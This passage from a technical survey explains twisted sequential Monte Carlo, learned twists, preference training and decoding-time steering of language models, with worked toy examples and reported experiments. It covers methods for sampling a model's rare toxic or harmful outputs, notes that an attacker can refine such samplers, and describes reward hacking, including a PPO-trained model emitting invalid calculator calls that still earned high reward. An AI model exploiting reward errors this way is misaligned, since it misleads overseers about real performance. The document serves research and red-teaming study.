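where ∇ log ψ(x) is the change to the network that raises log ψ(x) fastest. With the guessed scores in the toy model, the current twists put b first 69% of the time and the target 85%, so training raises the score of b relative to a until the shares agree. Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL because it punishes missing parts of the target, which should make the sampler less likely to drop a promising text early.

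| Method | What it fits | Texts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Probability of the property, by classification | Labelled texts, completed by the base model |
| Controlled Decoding, direct | Average reward, by squared error | Scored texts, completed by the base model |
| Controlled Decoding, one-step | One-step rule, by squared error | Any scored texts, plus next-token probabilities |
| Soft Q-learning | One-step rule, in logarithms | Any scored texts, plus next-token probabilities |
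| SIXO | Odds of target against base model | Samples from both |
| Contrastive twist learning | Forward KL at each length | Exact or weighted target samples, plus samples that follow the current twists |

### Why learning stalls without hits

All these methods need training texts that have the property. If it occurs once in a million texts and the training set has 100,000, there is a 90% chance that none of them has it. FUDGE then trains only on negative labels and learns to predict "no" for every input. The one-step methods propagate only zeros back from the ends of the texts. SIXO and contrastive learning have no target samples, and weighting the available texts by φ gives them all zero weight.

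Training a classifier on equal numbers of hits and misses changes the probabilities it learns. Yang and Klein suggest that balancing their labels this way would probably have improved their results, but in the toy model it would raise the twist for bad endings from 0.01 to 0.14 after a and from 0.5 to 0.94 after b. The ratio between the two twists would fall from 50 to under 7, and the sampler would start with b only 43% of the time. Converting the outputs to odds and dividing by the known ratio of misses to hits before balancing undoes this exactly, but only if the hits are typical of the base model.

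Another way is to split a rare property into more common ones. Yang and Klein's ten million training texts from GPT-2 Medium contained practically no correct couplets, so they used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings and multiplied the results, assuming the three are roughly independent. A smoother potential can also help. For their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues replaced a strict toxicity threshold with the classifier's probability of toxicity, so texts below the threshold still provided some signal. Other researchers learn twists through a series of increasingly rare events, an approach that belongs with the estimation of rare harms.

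### One predictor for safety and harm

A completed text either has a yes-or-no property or lacks it, so the optimal twists for the property and for its absence sum to one:

ψ*good(x) + ψ*bad(x) = 1.

In the toy model they are 0.99 and 0.01 after a, and 0.5 and 0.5 after b. Subtracting the output of a perfect predictor of safe endings from one gives a perfect predictor of harmful endings. With the twist-induced proposal, this new predictor would produce an exact sample of the model's failures on every attempt. The same holds for a classifier that outputs a probability φ, if φ is replaced with 1 − φ.

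Real predictors make errors, and the same error can affect the two samplers very differently. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance of a bad ending after *a* as 0.02 when the true chance is 0.01, and its estimate for *b* is correct.

| Ending sought | Correct twist after a | Mistaken twist after a | Starts with b, correct | Starts with b, mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
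| Bad | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.847 | 0.735 |

The twist for good endings changes by 1%, while the twist for bad endings doubles. The resulting forward KL divergence is about 0.000003 nats for the safe sampler and 0.036 for the harmful one. The gap widens as harm becomes rarer. If the true chance of harm is one in a million and the predictor outputs 1%, the safe twist is still only 1% too low, but the harmful twist is 10,000 times too high. A search for failures would waste most of its compute on such openings.

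Standard training does little to prevent this. Under the usual classification loss, mistaking 0.01 for 0.02 adds about as much loss as mistaking 0.5 for 0.54. A safety predictor can therefore be good enough for steering and still be a poor guide to failures. This gives defenders only limited protection, because an attacker can correct a poor twist with importance weights and resampling, using more computation. The asymmetry arises only because failures are rare, so for a model that usually misbehaves, the safe twist would be the one more sensitive to small errors.

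The complement argument fails for exponential rewards. The twist for a high reward is the average of exp(βr), and the twist for a low reward is the average of exp(−βr). One average still determines the other when only two reward values are possible, as in the toy model, but not when there are three. Take β = 1 and two openings, one that always leads to a reward of 0 and another that leads to +1 with probability 0.27 and −1 with probability 0.73. The average of exp(r) is 1 for both, so a perfect twist for high rewards gives them the same value. The average of exp(−r) is 1 for the first and 2.09 for the second, so a search for low rewards should favour the second by about two to one. Knowing one twist gives a lower bound on the other, since their product is never below 1, but one has to learn the second twist separately.

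### Checking a sampler from both sides

Zhao and colleagues add a matching upper bound to the lower bound on log Z from the previous section, which requires one exact sample from the target. They run the algorithm as usual, except that one particle follows the exact sample token by token, and every round of resampling keeps at least one copy of it. The average log estimate from such runs is never below log Z.

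One can check both bounds by hand with a single particle. Suppose the toy sampler draws its first token from the base model and then forces a bad ending. The weight is 0.01 after a and 0.5 after b. The average log weight is −4.21 over the sampler's own texts, which gives the lower bound, and −1.29 over the target's texts, which gives the upper bound. The true log Z is −2.83. The lower bound's gap of 1.38 is exactly the sampler's reverse KL divergence, and the upper bound's gap of 1.54 is its forward KL divergence. With more particles the bounds tighten, and the distance between them is at least the sum of the two divergences.

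The upper bound can reveal errors that the lower bound misses. The proposal from the previous section starts with "a" 99.9% of the time and usually gives an estimate of 0.009. An exact sample starts with "b" 85% of the time, and including one that does among 100 particles raises the estimate to about 0.51. The gap between 0.009 and 0.51 shows that something is wrong, even if the correct value of 0.059 is unknown.

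The drawback is that this method needs an exact sample from the posterior. If the desired property is rare, one may have to find such a sample by rejection sampling, which requires the heavy computation that twists are supposed to avoid. Some tasks provide an exact sample without this extra computation. For example, if the task is to fill in the text before a given continuation, one can sample a long text from the base model and treat its second half as the given continuation. The first half is then an exact sample from the posterior.

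### The experiments of 2024

Zhao and colleagues worked with models that were small even by the standards of the time. They used TinyStories-33M, which has 33 million parameters, to generate children's stories that were scored for toxicity by a classifier, and GPT-2 Medium to generate one-star product reviews. In a third task, they used TinyStories to fill in 15 tokens that would lead into a given 10-token continuation.

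The first experiment used the strict target, a toxicity rating above 99%. Importance sampling from the base model generally found no such stories. Adding learned twists and resampling eventually brought the two bounds together. The twist-induced proposal achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference because the twists had already guided the choice of tokens.

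They then used their bounds to compare single samples from six methods. Two of these retrain the model itself to act as the sampler: PPO, which minimises reverse KL, and distributional policy gradient, which minimises forward KL. The table gives the forward KL divergence in nats, where lower is better.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
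| Soft Q-learning | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

Contrastive learning did best on the first two tasks, where training relied on approximate target samples, though PPO had the lowest reverse KL on toxic stories (0.98 against 1.11 for contrastive learning). This is expected, since PPO minimises reverse KL. On the third task, where exact target samples were available, distributional policy gradient had clearly the lowest KL in both directions. SIXO also did better than contrastive learning on this task. SIXO draws exact negative samples from the base model, while contrastive learning has to approximate its negative samples.

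The ranking of twist methods thus depends on the supply of target samples, and no method was best in every setting. The tasks were short and the models were tiny, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. A 2026 benchmark tested contrastive twist learning again.

### Moving the base model closer to a rare target

*Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) made the toxic-story task harder by raising the classifier's probability to a power β. At β = 1, rejection sampling accepts 0.99% of stories, and the accepted stories have an average toxicity of only 0.38. At β = 10, the average rises to 0.91, but the acceptance rate falls to 0.06%.

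The method alternates between training a twist and training the model. It first learns a twist for the original model, uses it to draw stories with sequential Monte Carlo, and trains the model to imitate those stories. The new model, p1, produces toxic text more often, so a second twist has more examples of it to learn from. The cycle then repeats.

If they kept the old potential, each round would multiply in the preference for toxicity again and push the target further out. They therefore replace it with

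φ1(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / p1(y).

Multiplying φ1(y) by p1(y) gives p0(y)φ(y), so the target stays the same whatever the new model has learned. If p1 matched the target, φ1 would be the same for every text and no twist would be needed.

With each round, the samples came closer to the target in toxicity and variety, and the sampler needed fewer particles. The method also did better than DPO and GRPO, two standard ways of fine-tuning a model directly on the toxicity score.

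The forward KL divergence from the target to the twist-induced proposal improved much less, falling from 7.97 nats to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two. The acceptance rate allows a rough comparison with the original model. Since log(1/0.0006) is 7.4, and the accepted stories' average toxicity of 0.91 lowers this by at least 0.9, the same divergence for the original model is at most about 6.5 nats. If these figures are comparable, none of the learned proposals covers the target better than the original model, although the samples drawn with their help are far more toxic. A sampler that finds some kinds of toxic story easily and nearly always misses others would produce this pattern.

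Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues' strict target was even rarer, yet they sampled it almost exactly using their twists. Kim, Nam and Lee used a small, simple network for the twist to keep sampling fast, which they name as part of the problem. A larger network could represent better twists, but it would slow sampling because it has to run at every token of every particle.

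## Training or prompting a model to act as the sampler

The methods described so far leave the base model unchanged and correct its sampling during generation. Another approach is to build a second model whose ordinary samples follow the target, at least roughly. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, call this amortised inference. Most of the computation happens during training, and each later sample takes no more computation than generating ordinary text.

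### Preference training as posterior sampling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known method of this kind, although its usual description mentions only rewards and a penalty. To see the connection, take any model π and write out its reverse KL divergence from the reward target p0(y) exp(βr(y))/Z:

KL(π ‖ target) = average under π of log [π(y) Z / (p0(y) exp(βr(y)))]

= KL(π ‖ base model) − β × (average r under π) + log Z.

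Dividing by β and rearranging gives the identity from the first section. The objective of preference training, the average of r under π minus (1/β) KL(π ‖ base model), is therefore highest when π equals the target. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means finding the distribution closest to the posterior among those a network can represent.

Suppose the toy model earns a reward of 1 for a bad ending and 0 for a good one, with β = 1. The target ends badly 15% of the time and scores 0.097 on this objective, compared with 0.059 for the base model. The posterior always ends badly but scores −1.83, which is its reward of 1 minus its distance of 2.83 nats from the base model.

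To make a rare property common, the penalty has to be weak. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the β at which the target has the property with probability μ:

β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p(S))/p(S)).

To reach a hit rate of 90%, the toy model needs β = 5, and a property with probability one in a million needs β = 16. Dymetman suggests choosing μ directly because the same β has very different effects on different base models.

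The identity describes only the best possible outcome of training with the usual penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) considers a penalty in the other direction, KL(base model ‖ π). The best model is then p0(y)/(β(c − r(y))), where the constant c exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one, so the probabilities no longer depend exponentially on reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a set distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account does not explain the observation that average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

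### What each divergence rewards

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, describe reverse-KL and forward-KL training with one formula. Both draw texts from the model in training and move its weights in the direction

average under π of [credit(y) × ∇ log π(y)],

where the credit is log(target(y)/π(y)) for reverse KL and target(y)/π(y) for forward KL.

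Suppose we train the toy model towards the posterior for bad endings, and it now writes "b, ends badly" 98% of the time, "a, ends badly" 1% and good endings 1%. Forward KL gives the a-failure a credit of 15 and the b-failure 0.86, so training pushes the model strongly towards the a-failure, which it rarely writes. Reverse KL gives them 2.7 and −0.15, so the push is much weaker. It also gives good endings a credit of minus infinity, because they have zero probability under the posterior. As Dymetman points out, a standard language model gives every text some probability, so its reverse KL from a yes-or-no posterior is always infinite. Training with reverse KL can only approach that posterior through reward targets with increasingly large β.

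This would be harmless if the network could represent every target exactly. But suppose the toy model can learn to end badly every time after *b* and at most half the time after *a*. The table shows how often the best model under this limit starts with *a*.

| β | Target | Best model by reverse KL | Best model by forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 15% | 2.4% | 15% |
| 20 | 15% | 0.02% | 15% |

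Under reverse KL, starting with a loses half the reward, and β multiplies that loss in the exponent. Raising β from 10 to 20 multiplies the odds against a by about 150. At β = 20, the reverse-KL model ends badly 99.99% of the time and has effectively dropped the rarer route. The forward-KL model keeps that route but ends badly only 92% of the time. Rare properties need a large β, so reverse KL is most likely to drop routes when the property is rare.

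Dymetman computes a similar case exactly, with sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine of the 27 valid, but the trained model can use only the previous token to choose the next one. At β = 5, the model trained with reverse KL puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 10 it puts 97% on one of them. The best model by forward KL stays much closer to the posterior, but 39% of its output is valid, barely more than the base model's 35%.

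A model can collapse even when it is able to represent the posterior. Dymetman found that this happened when training started from the base model with a weak penalty. When Go and colleagues used reverse-KL training with a target the network could represent, the variety of its texts fell sharply at first but then recovered. Whether variety recovers seems to depend on the strength of the penalty and the details of the optimisation.

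Sometimes the target distribution itself is too narrow, and a better training algorithm would only reproduce the problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that with unequal rewards and a weak penalty, even the exact optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. If the toy model's a-failure has a reward of 0.9 and its b-failure a reward of 1, the a-failure's share of the target's bad endings falls from 15% to 2.4% at β = 20.

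### Policy gradients in practice

PPO, the policy gradient method in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, needs only a reward and the model's own samples. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) says standard training uses reverse KL for this reason, whereas computing forward KL directly would require samples from the target. The paper's method approximates forward KL within a group of answers to the same prompt. This can rebalance the answers in the group, but it cannot restore a kind of answer that the model no longer produces.

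Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) show how severe the collapse can be in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They used PPO with a KL penalty to train GPT-2 to write text that a classifier rated very positive. Of 10,000 samples, 4,418 were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, and another 3,560 were copies of a second sentence.

Larger models trained on harder tasks also lose variety. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. After training with GRPO, a relative of PPO, and no KL penalty, the model did much better than the original on a single attempt but worse when both had 16 attempts. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. A strong KL penalty reduced the damage, leaving only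 three previously solvable problems unsolved, but it also improved results on fewer problems. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty.

### Distributional policy gradients

Distributional policy gradients minimise forward KL without samples from the target. They draw texts from a proposal q and weight each text y by target(y)/q(y), which is the importance weight from earlier sections divided by Z.

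Khalifa and colleagues built on this with a method called generation with distributional control, which specifies a target distribution and then trains a model to match it. The training samples come from a proposal model, which starts as the base model and is replaced by a copy of the model in training whenever that copy would be closer to the target. In 17 experiments with constraints based on words, topics or classifiers, the method came closer to the target in forward KL than three reinforcement learning baselines and produced more varied text. After 30,000 training steps, however, some of its texts still lacked the desired property.

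The target can also specify proportions across the model's whole output, which a yes-or-no test of a single text cannot do. The potential for such a target is the exponential of a weighted sum of text features, with weights chosen to give the features the desired averages. For example, a version of GPT-2 trained on biographies wrote about women only 7% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50%, while otherwise staying as close as possible to the original model. Training raised the share to about 36%.

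Forward-KL training is noisy because it gives large credits to texts that the model π produces too rarely relative to the target. Go and colleagues compared four divergences and found that training with forward KL often ended further from the target than training with the others, even when they measured the distance in forward KL. Reverse KL generally produced more texts with the desired property but less variety, and forward KL did the opposite. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, usually balanced the two well. Its credit, log(1 + target(y)/π(y)) − log 2, grows slowly for texts the model neglects and never falls below −log 2 for unwanted ones. The differences between the divergences persisted in GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

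Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. On the Lean problems, a setting near the forward end solved the most problems in 256 attempts and still beat the original model on a single attempt. Settings near the reverse end matched standard reinforcement learning on a single attempt. These results come from one base model and one task.

### GFlowNet fine-tuning

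A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a positive reward. To sample the target, the reward R(y) is p0(y)φ(y). Hu and colleagues train on pairs of texts in which one continues the other. If x is the shorter text and xc the longer one, the trained model q should satisfy

R(x) q(c | x) q(end | xc) = R(xc) q(end | x).

The odds of stopping at x rather than writing c and then stopping should equal the ratio of the two rewards. The loss is the squared logarithm of the odds divided by the reward ratio. A model that matches the target makes this loss zero for every x and c, so the training texts can come from any source that could produce every text. Hu and colleagues mix current samples, samples drawn with altered randomness, and stored texts from earlier in training, which lets them use a rare success many times.

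In their simplest demonstration, they ask GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. PPO taught it to give valid numbers but left it strongly biased towards some of them, while GFlowNet training made its distribution nearly uniform, reducing the KL divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001. The two methods had different targets, however. PPO rewarded every valid number equally, and with a KL penalty the ideal result would keep the base model's bias among valid numbers.

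A more informative test had the model solve arithmetic problems by writing out the steps, using a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers. On new four-number problems, GFlowNet training reached 75% accuracy, compared with 20% for supervised fine-tuning and 14% for PPO. On five-number problems, the figures were 41%, 13% and 6%. Hu and colleagues found that the model trained with PPO had learned to write sequences that earned high rewards but were not valid calculator calls. They also acknowledge that finding good texts in the first place remains an open problem.

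### Fine-tuning on hits

The most direct method is to collect hits by rejection sampling and train the base model to imitate them. Standard supervised training maximises the average log probability of the hits, and because each hit is an exact sample from the posterior, this is the same as minimising forward KL. Kruszewski and colleagues show that distributional policy gradients reduce to this method if all the samples come from the base model.

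The drawback of fine-tuning on hits is that collecting them can take many draws. A thousand hits take about 17,000 draws from the toy model, but would take about a billion if the property had probability one in a million. A small collection can also miss a route by chance. In the toy model, there is a 19% chance that none of ten hits starts with "a". Methods that train on their own samples try to reduce the number of draws by producing hits more often as they improve, but they also start from the base model, where hits are rare. Xun and colleagues found no earlier training method that was more efficient than fine-tuning on hits.

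| Method | What it minimises | Texts it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | Reverse KL from the reward target | The model's current samples |
| Distributional policy gradients | Forward KL | Weighted samples from the current model |
| Generation with distributional control | Forward KL | Weighted samples from the closest model so far |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | Squared error in log probability ratios | Texts from any source that can produce every text |
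| Fine-tuning on hits | Forward KL | Exact posterior samples |

### Prompts and steering vectors

A sampler that needs much less compute is the base model with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for the property. Another adds a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's activations (the internal values it computes as it processes and generates text). Neither changes the weights, and generating a text takes about as much compute as with the base model alone.

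Both training and prompting can greatly raise the hit rate, but neither ensures that the hits follow the posterior. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every hit by the same factor, 1/p(S), while an instruction changes each text's probability depending on how the model responds to it. A model told to use the word "amazing" might open every reply with it, even if the word normally appears later. Suppose an instruction makes the toy model start with each token half the time and end badly 90% of the time after either. The hit rate rises from 6% to 90%, but half the failures now start with a, compared with 15% under the posterior.

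Importance weights can correct this, because the probability of each text under the prompted model can still be computed. In the example, weights of 0.02 for the a-failure and 0.11 for the b-failure restore the right proportions. The weights cannot recover kinds of failure that the instruction makes so unlikely that no sample contains them. Several prompts together can cover more of the posterior, and Xun and colleagues test weighted mixtures of up to 16. A steering vector is even less flexible than a prompt. It can vary only in its direction, its strength and where in the network it is added, whereas matching the posterior may require a different adjustment after every partial text. Xun and colleagues found that prompts and steering were easy to set up but stopped improving well short of the posterior.

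### Where the computation goes

Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning and methods that act during generation as two ways of approximating the same posterior. Multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities by the optimal twists from the previous section and rescaling gives exactly the probabilities of a perfectly fine-tuned model. Conversely, dividing the fine-tuned model's probabilities by the base model's recovers the twists, up to a common factor.

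The approaches therefore differ in when they do their computation. Rejection sampling needs no preparation but takes 1/p(S) draws on average for each accepted sample. Sequential Monte Carlo with a hand-written score also needs little preparation, but it runs many particles for each text. Learned twists move part of the computation into training, and fine-tuning moves nearly all of it there.

Suppose someone draws a billion samples to collect 1,000 hits for a one-in-a-million property, and fine-tuning on those hits produces a model that hits half the time. Each further hit then takes about two draws instead of a million. The first 1,000 hits had to be collected before training, so training helps only someone who needs many more or wants to use the sampler on other prompts. Hu and colleagues train across many prompts so that the model can handle a new one without a new search.

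## Steering a model towards grammar, correctness and safety

How well steering works depends on the potential as much as on the sampler, and researchers have had their clearest successes where the potential is most reliable. A program can check with certainty whether a database query follows the rules of its language, but judging whether reasoning is sound or an answer is safe usually takes a trained model, which can make mistakes.

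### Code, queries and molecules

Token masking has to check every possible next token, which is far too slow if the check involves running a program on test data. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* therefore uses a grammar to mask tokens in the proposal, and a slower check to score only the text that each particle has drawn. The weights also correct for the bias that masking introduces.

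The table compares this method, using ten particles, with the unaided model and with masking alone. The figures for molecules are scores from 0 to 1 for resemblance to known drugs, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Slow check | Unaided model | Masking only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal of a plan | Simulate the plan and compare the result | 6% | 9% | 42% |
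| Write data-science code | Run the finished statements and look for errors | 21% | not needed | 41% |
| Write database queries | Check that each column belongs to a queried table | 53% | 56% | 62% |
| Propose molecules | Check that the partial formula is chemically valid | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the code, and 8-billion-parameter versions did the other tasks. On every task except database queries, a small model with the full method beat a model more than eight times its size.

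The slow checks gave large gains on the same three tasks and a small one on database queries. Correcting the weights helped less but never made results worse. Resampling improved results on all tasks except database queries. It also saved computation. On three of the tasks, the full method did at least as well as importance sampling that used ten times as many particles. The slow checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because some need to run only at the end of a statement or clause.

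Even an exact check may cover only part of what the user wants. The paper measures how well an answer's weight predicts its score, and found a correlation of 0.83 for molecules but only 0.37 for data-science code. The correlation for code is probably lower because the check detects only crashes, and a program can run without crashing and still compute the wrong thing.

### Sentence structure

English is harder to check than a programming language, because sentences are often ambiguous and no simple grammar covers them all. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) let the user specify a tree of grammatical categories, and the sampler fills in the words. The potential is the probability that a neural parser assigns to that tree. This parser has an F1 score of 95.4, where 100 would mean that it finds every phrase and adds no wrong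 ones. A second parser, which reads only the words generated so far, supplies the intermediate scores.

Prompting alone did badly at this. GPT-4's sentences had an F1 score of 47 against the requested trees, or 53 when given five examples. It tended to add adjectives and adverbs that the tree had no place for. Even when the prompt contained a sentence with exactly the right structure, which GPT-4 could have copied, the score was only 70.

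GPT-2 Large scored 12 when sampling with no information about the tree. Sequential Monte Carlo with 20 particles drawn from the model raised this to 28. The researchers then changed the proposal, multiplying the model's probabilities by those of a simple word model that was given the part of speech that had to come next. This raised the score to 94 with only six particles. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 93 with the same proposal.

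The proposal thus mattered far more than the number of particles, as expected when the base model almost never produces the right structure by chance. However, the word model's limited vocabulary made the sentences more repetitive, especially with GPT-2. The sampler also stops at the required number of words, so it sometimes returns an unfinished sentence.

### Grammar for language learners

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) steers small chat models to use the construction a language student is practising, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". While a reply is unfinished, a quick text search gives a better score to particles that contain a promising word such as "enjoy". When the reply is complete, the language-processing library spaCy parses it to check that the whole construction is there. A separate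 model, GPT-5-nano, judged the results, so the accuracy figures do not come from the same potential that steered the models.

For five constructions with hand-written potentials, eight particles raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters from 58% to 98%. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger that relied on detailed prompts and an extra validation step. Restricting replies to a vocabulary of about 3,400 words that advanced beginners know lowered the small model's accuracy from 95% to 85% with four particles, but it still reached 94% with eight.

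The next test required up to six constructions in one reply, from a set of 29. This time GPT-5.4 wrote the potentials. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 49% with one particle, 72% with eight and 78% with 32. Glandorf and colleagues had reached 69% on the same task with FUDGE, which requires a trained classifier for each construction.

Some of the potentials that GPT-5.4 wrote were faulty. McCurdy and colleagues fixed common coding errors with a script and rewrote by hand the potentials for eight constructions where accuracy stayed low. They then had GPT-5.4 write potentials for all 1,222 constructions in a standard reference list, correcting these only with the script. With 16 particles, the Llama model's accuracy was 89% at the easiest level and 75% at the hardest. GPT-5.4 was more accurate when simply asked for the construction, reaching 95% and 96%, but the method needs the large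 model only once, to write the potentials, and the small model can then run on a student's own device.

### Mathematical reasoning

A new mathematics problem has no answer key, so the sampler has to rely on a learned estimate of correctness. A common approach is to sample many solutions, score each with a trained verifier, and choose the final answer with the highest total score. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that this is importance sampling with the verifier's score as the weight. This approach uses as much computation on solutions that go wrong in the first line as on the others.

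Their method resamples partial solutions at the ends of reasoning steps, up to five times per solution. A network learns to estimate the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. It trains on whole solutions labelled right or wrong, so no person has to grade individual steps. This probability is the optimal twist ψ*, but the method uses its square root instead.

The toy model shows why. The twist ψ* is optimal only if the proposal uses it too. Here, as in their method, every token comes from the base model, so a particle that has survived resampling can still fail. Suppose we want bad endings and resample after the first token. With ψ* as the twist, a bad ending gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 after a and 1/0.5 = 2 after b, so the estimate of Z depends heavily on a few rare particles. With √ψ* as the twist, the weights are 10 and 1.4, and the variance of the estimate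 is 2.5 times lower, ignoring the noise from resampling itself.

Feng and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on 500 harder problems from the MATH collection. For each method, they took a vote over 240 solutions, and they resampled within batches of 40. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
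|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Best result from three standard verifiers | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| Resampling, then equal votes | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| Resampling, then weighted votes | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

Resampling helped even when all votes counted equally, so it improved the solutions and not just the final choice among them. The full method beat the best standard verifier by 1.2 to 5.6 points. Using ψ* without the square root gave worse results, and so did estimates learned from another model's solutions. A verifier that judged only whether each step was correct also did worse as a guide. A correct step can still leave the model unlikely to finish the problem.

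### Code, mathematics and science with one sampler

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested their sampler on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using unit tests as the reward. They also tested it on MATH and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using trained reward models. With 16 particles, the sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 88% on HumanEval, from 50% to 79% on MATH and from 28% to 38% on GPQA.

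These gains come only partly from the reward. The target also raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, which favours answers that were already likely under that model. This sharpening helps even without a reward. On MATH, a sampler that used only sharpening scored 72%, about the same as the 71% of a simpler sequential Monte Carlo method that used the reward. The table therefore shows the gain in percentage points over the best sampling method that uses no reward, which is a fairer comparison.

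| Model | HumanEval | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 29.4 | 14.0 | −0.6 |

For all three models, the gain is largest where the reward comes from running the program and smallest on the science questions. This fits the idea that the quality of the check limits steering, though the tasks also differ in other ways. The HumanEval figures may overstate how well the method works if the same unit tests guided the sampler and graded its answers, which the paper does not specify. The figures for the competing methods mostly come from an earlier paper.

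The sampler also compares well with retraining. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74% on MATH after GRPO training on mathematics, five points below the steered model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about the same with either approach, 78.5% with training and 78.2% with steering.

### When the potential is wrong

A perfect sampler reproduces every error in its potential. Suppose a filter for the toy model detects all bad endings after b but none after a. The posterior then ends badly 0.009/0.950 = 0.9% of the time, down from 5.9%, and all the remaining bad endings come after a. Adding particles would only bring the output closer to this flawed posterior.

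False positives matter most when the desired property is rare. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of texts with the property and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. If 94% of the base model's texts have the property, then so do more than 99.9% of the accepted ones. But if only one text in a thousand has it, just 9% of the accepted texts are genuine:

0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.087.

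An exact parser can steer a model towards a very rare structure because it has no false positives.

With a graded reward, stronger steering can make the output worse. Suppose a reward model for the toy model assigns 0.9 to good endings and 0.1 to bad endings after `b`, but mistakenly assigns 1.0 to bad endings after `a`. The target is still p0(y) exp(βr(y))/Z.

| β | Average reward | Bad endings |
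|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.861 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.900 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.903 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 0.959 | 59% |

Moderate steering removes most of the failures because it mainly suppresses those that the reward model scores low. Stronger steering can then raise the reward further only by producing more of the failures that the reward model scores as highly as excellent answers. The average reward rises throughout, so it does not show that these failures are increasing.

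Feng and colleagues found an error of this kind in mathematical verifiers. Some verifiers estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and one way to score the whole solution is to multiply these estimates. Each estimate is at most 1, so adding a step can never raise the product. The score therefore favours short solutions whether or not they are right, and it performed poorly in all the experiments. Using only the last estimate removed the bias and worked better.

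### Human preferences

Preferences are harder to check than mathematics because people disagree about them and a reward model can only estimate what they would choose. Mudgal and colleagues first used Controlled Decoding to steer for length, which a program can measure exactly. Choosing among six blocks at a time matched choosing among 50 complete answers. With a learned reward for being helpful and harmless, choosing by block clearly improved on the base model but fell short of choosing among complete answers. Steering token by token helped little.

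The scorers for partial texts were probably part of the problem. On new pairs of answers, they agreed with human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the full reward model and 50% for guessing. The researchers blame noisy training data. A parser's F1 score of 95 is not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the scorers provide much weaker guidance than a parser does.

Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made answers longer. When the researchers added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the steered answers won fewer comparisons against the base model's, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from length alone. The researchers could change the balance between the two goals without retraining anything, and the same scorers also worked on other models in the PaLM 2 family.

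The strength of steering matters here for the reason the toy example illustrates. Mudgal and colleagues compared only models within 10 nats of the base model because models further away show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. Choosing the best of K complete answers moves the model by at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats, or 2.9 nats for K = 50. Choosing block by block applies this limit to each block, so ten blocks with six candidates each can move the model by up to 9.6 nats. A method that needs fewer candidates can therefore also exploit errors in the reward much faster.

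The researchers report in their impact statement that alignment techniques improved safety inconsistently. They conclude that applying them to safety "needs to be done with extreme caution".

### Safety during decoding

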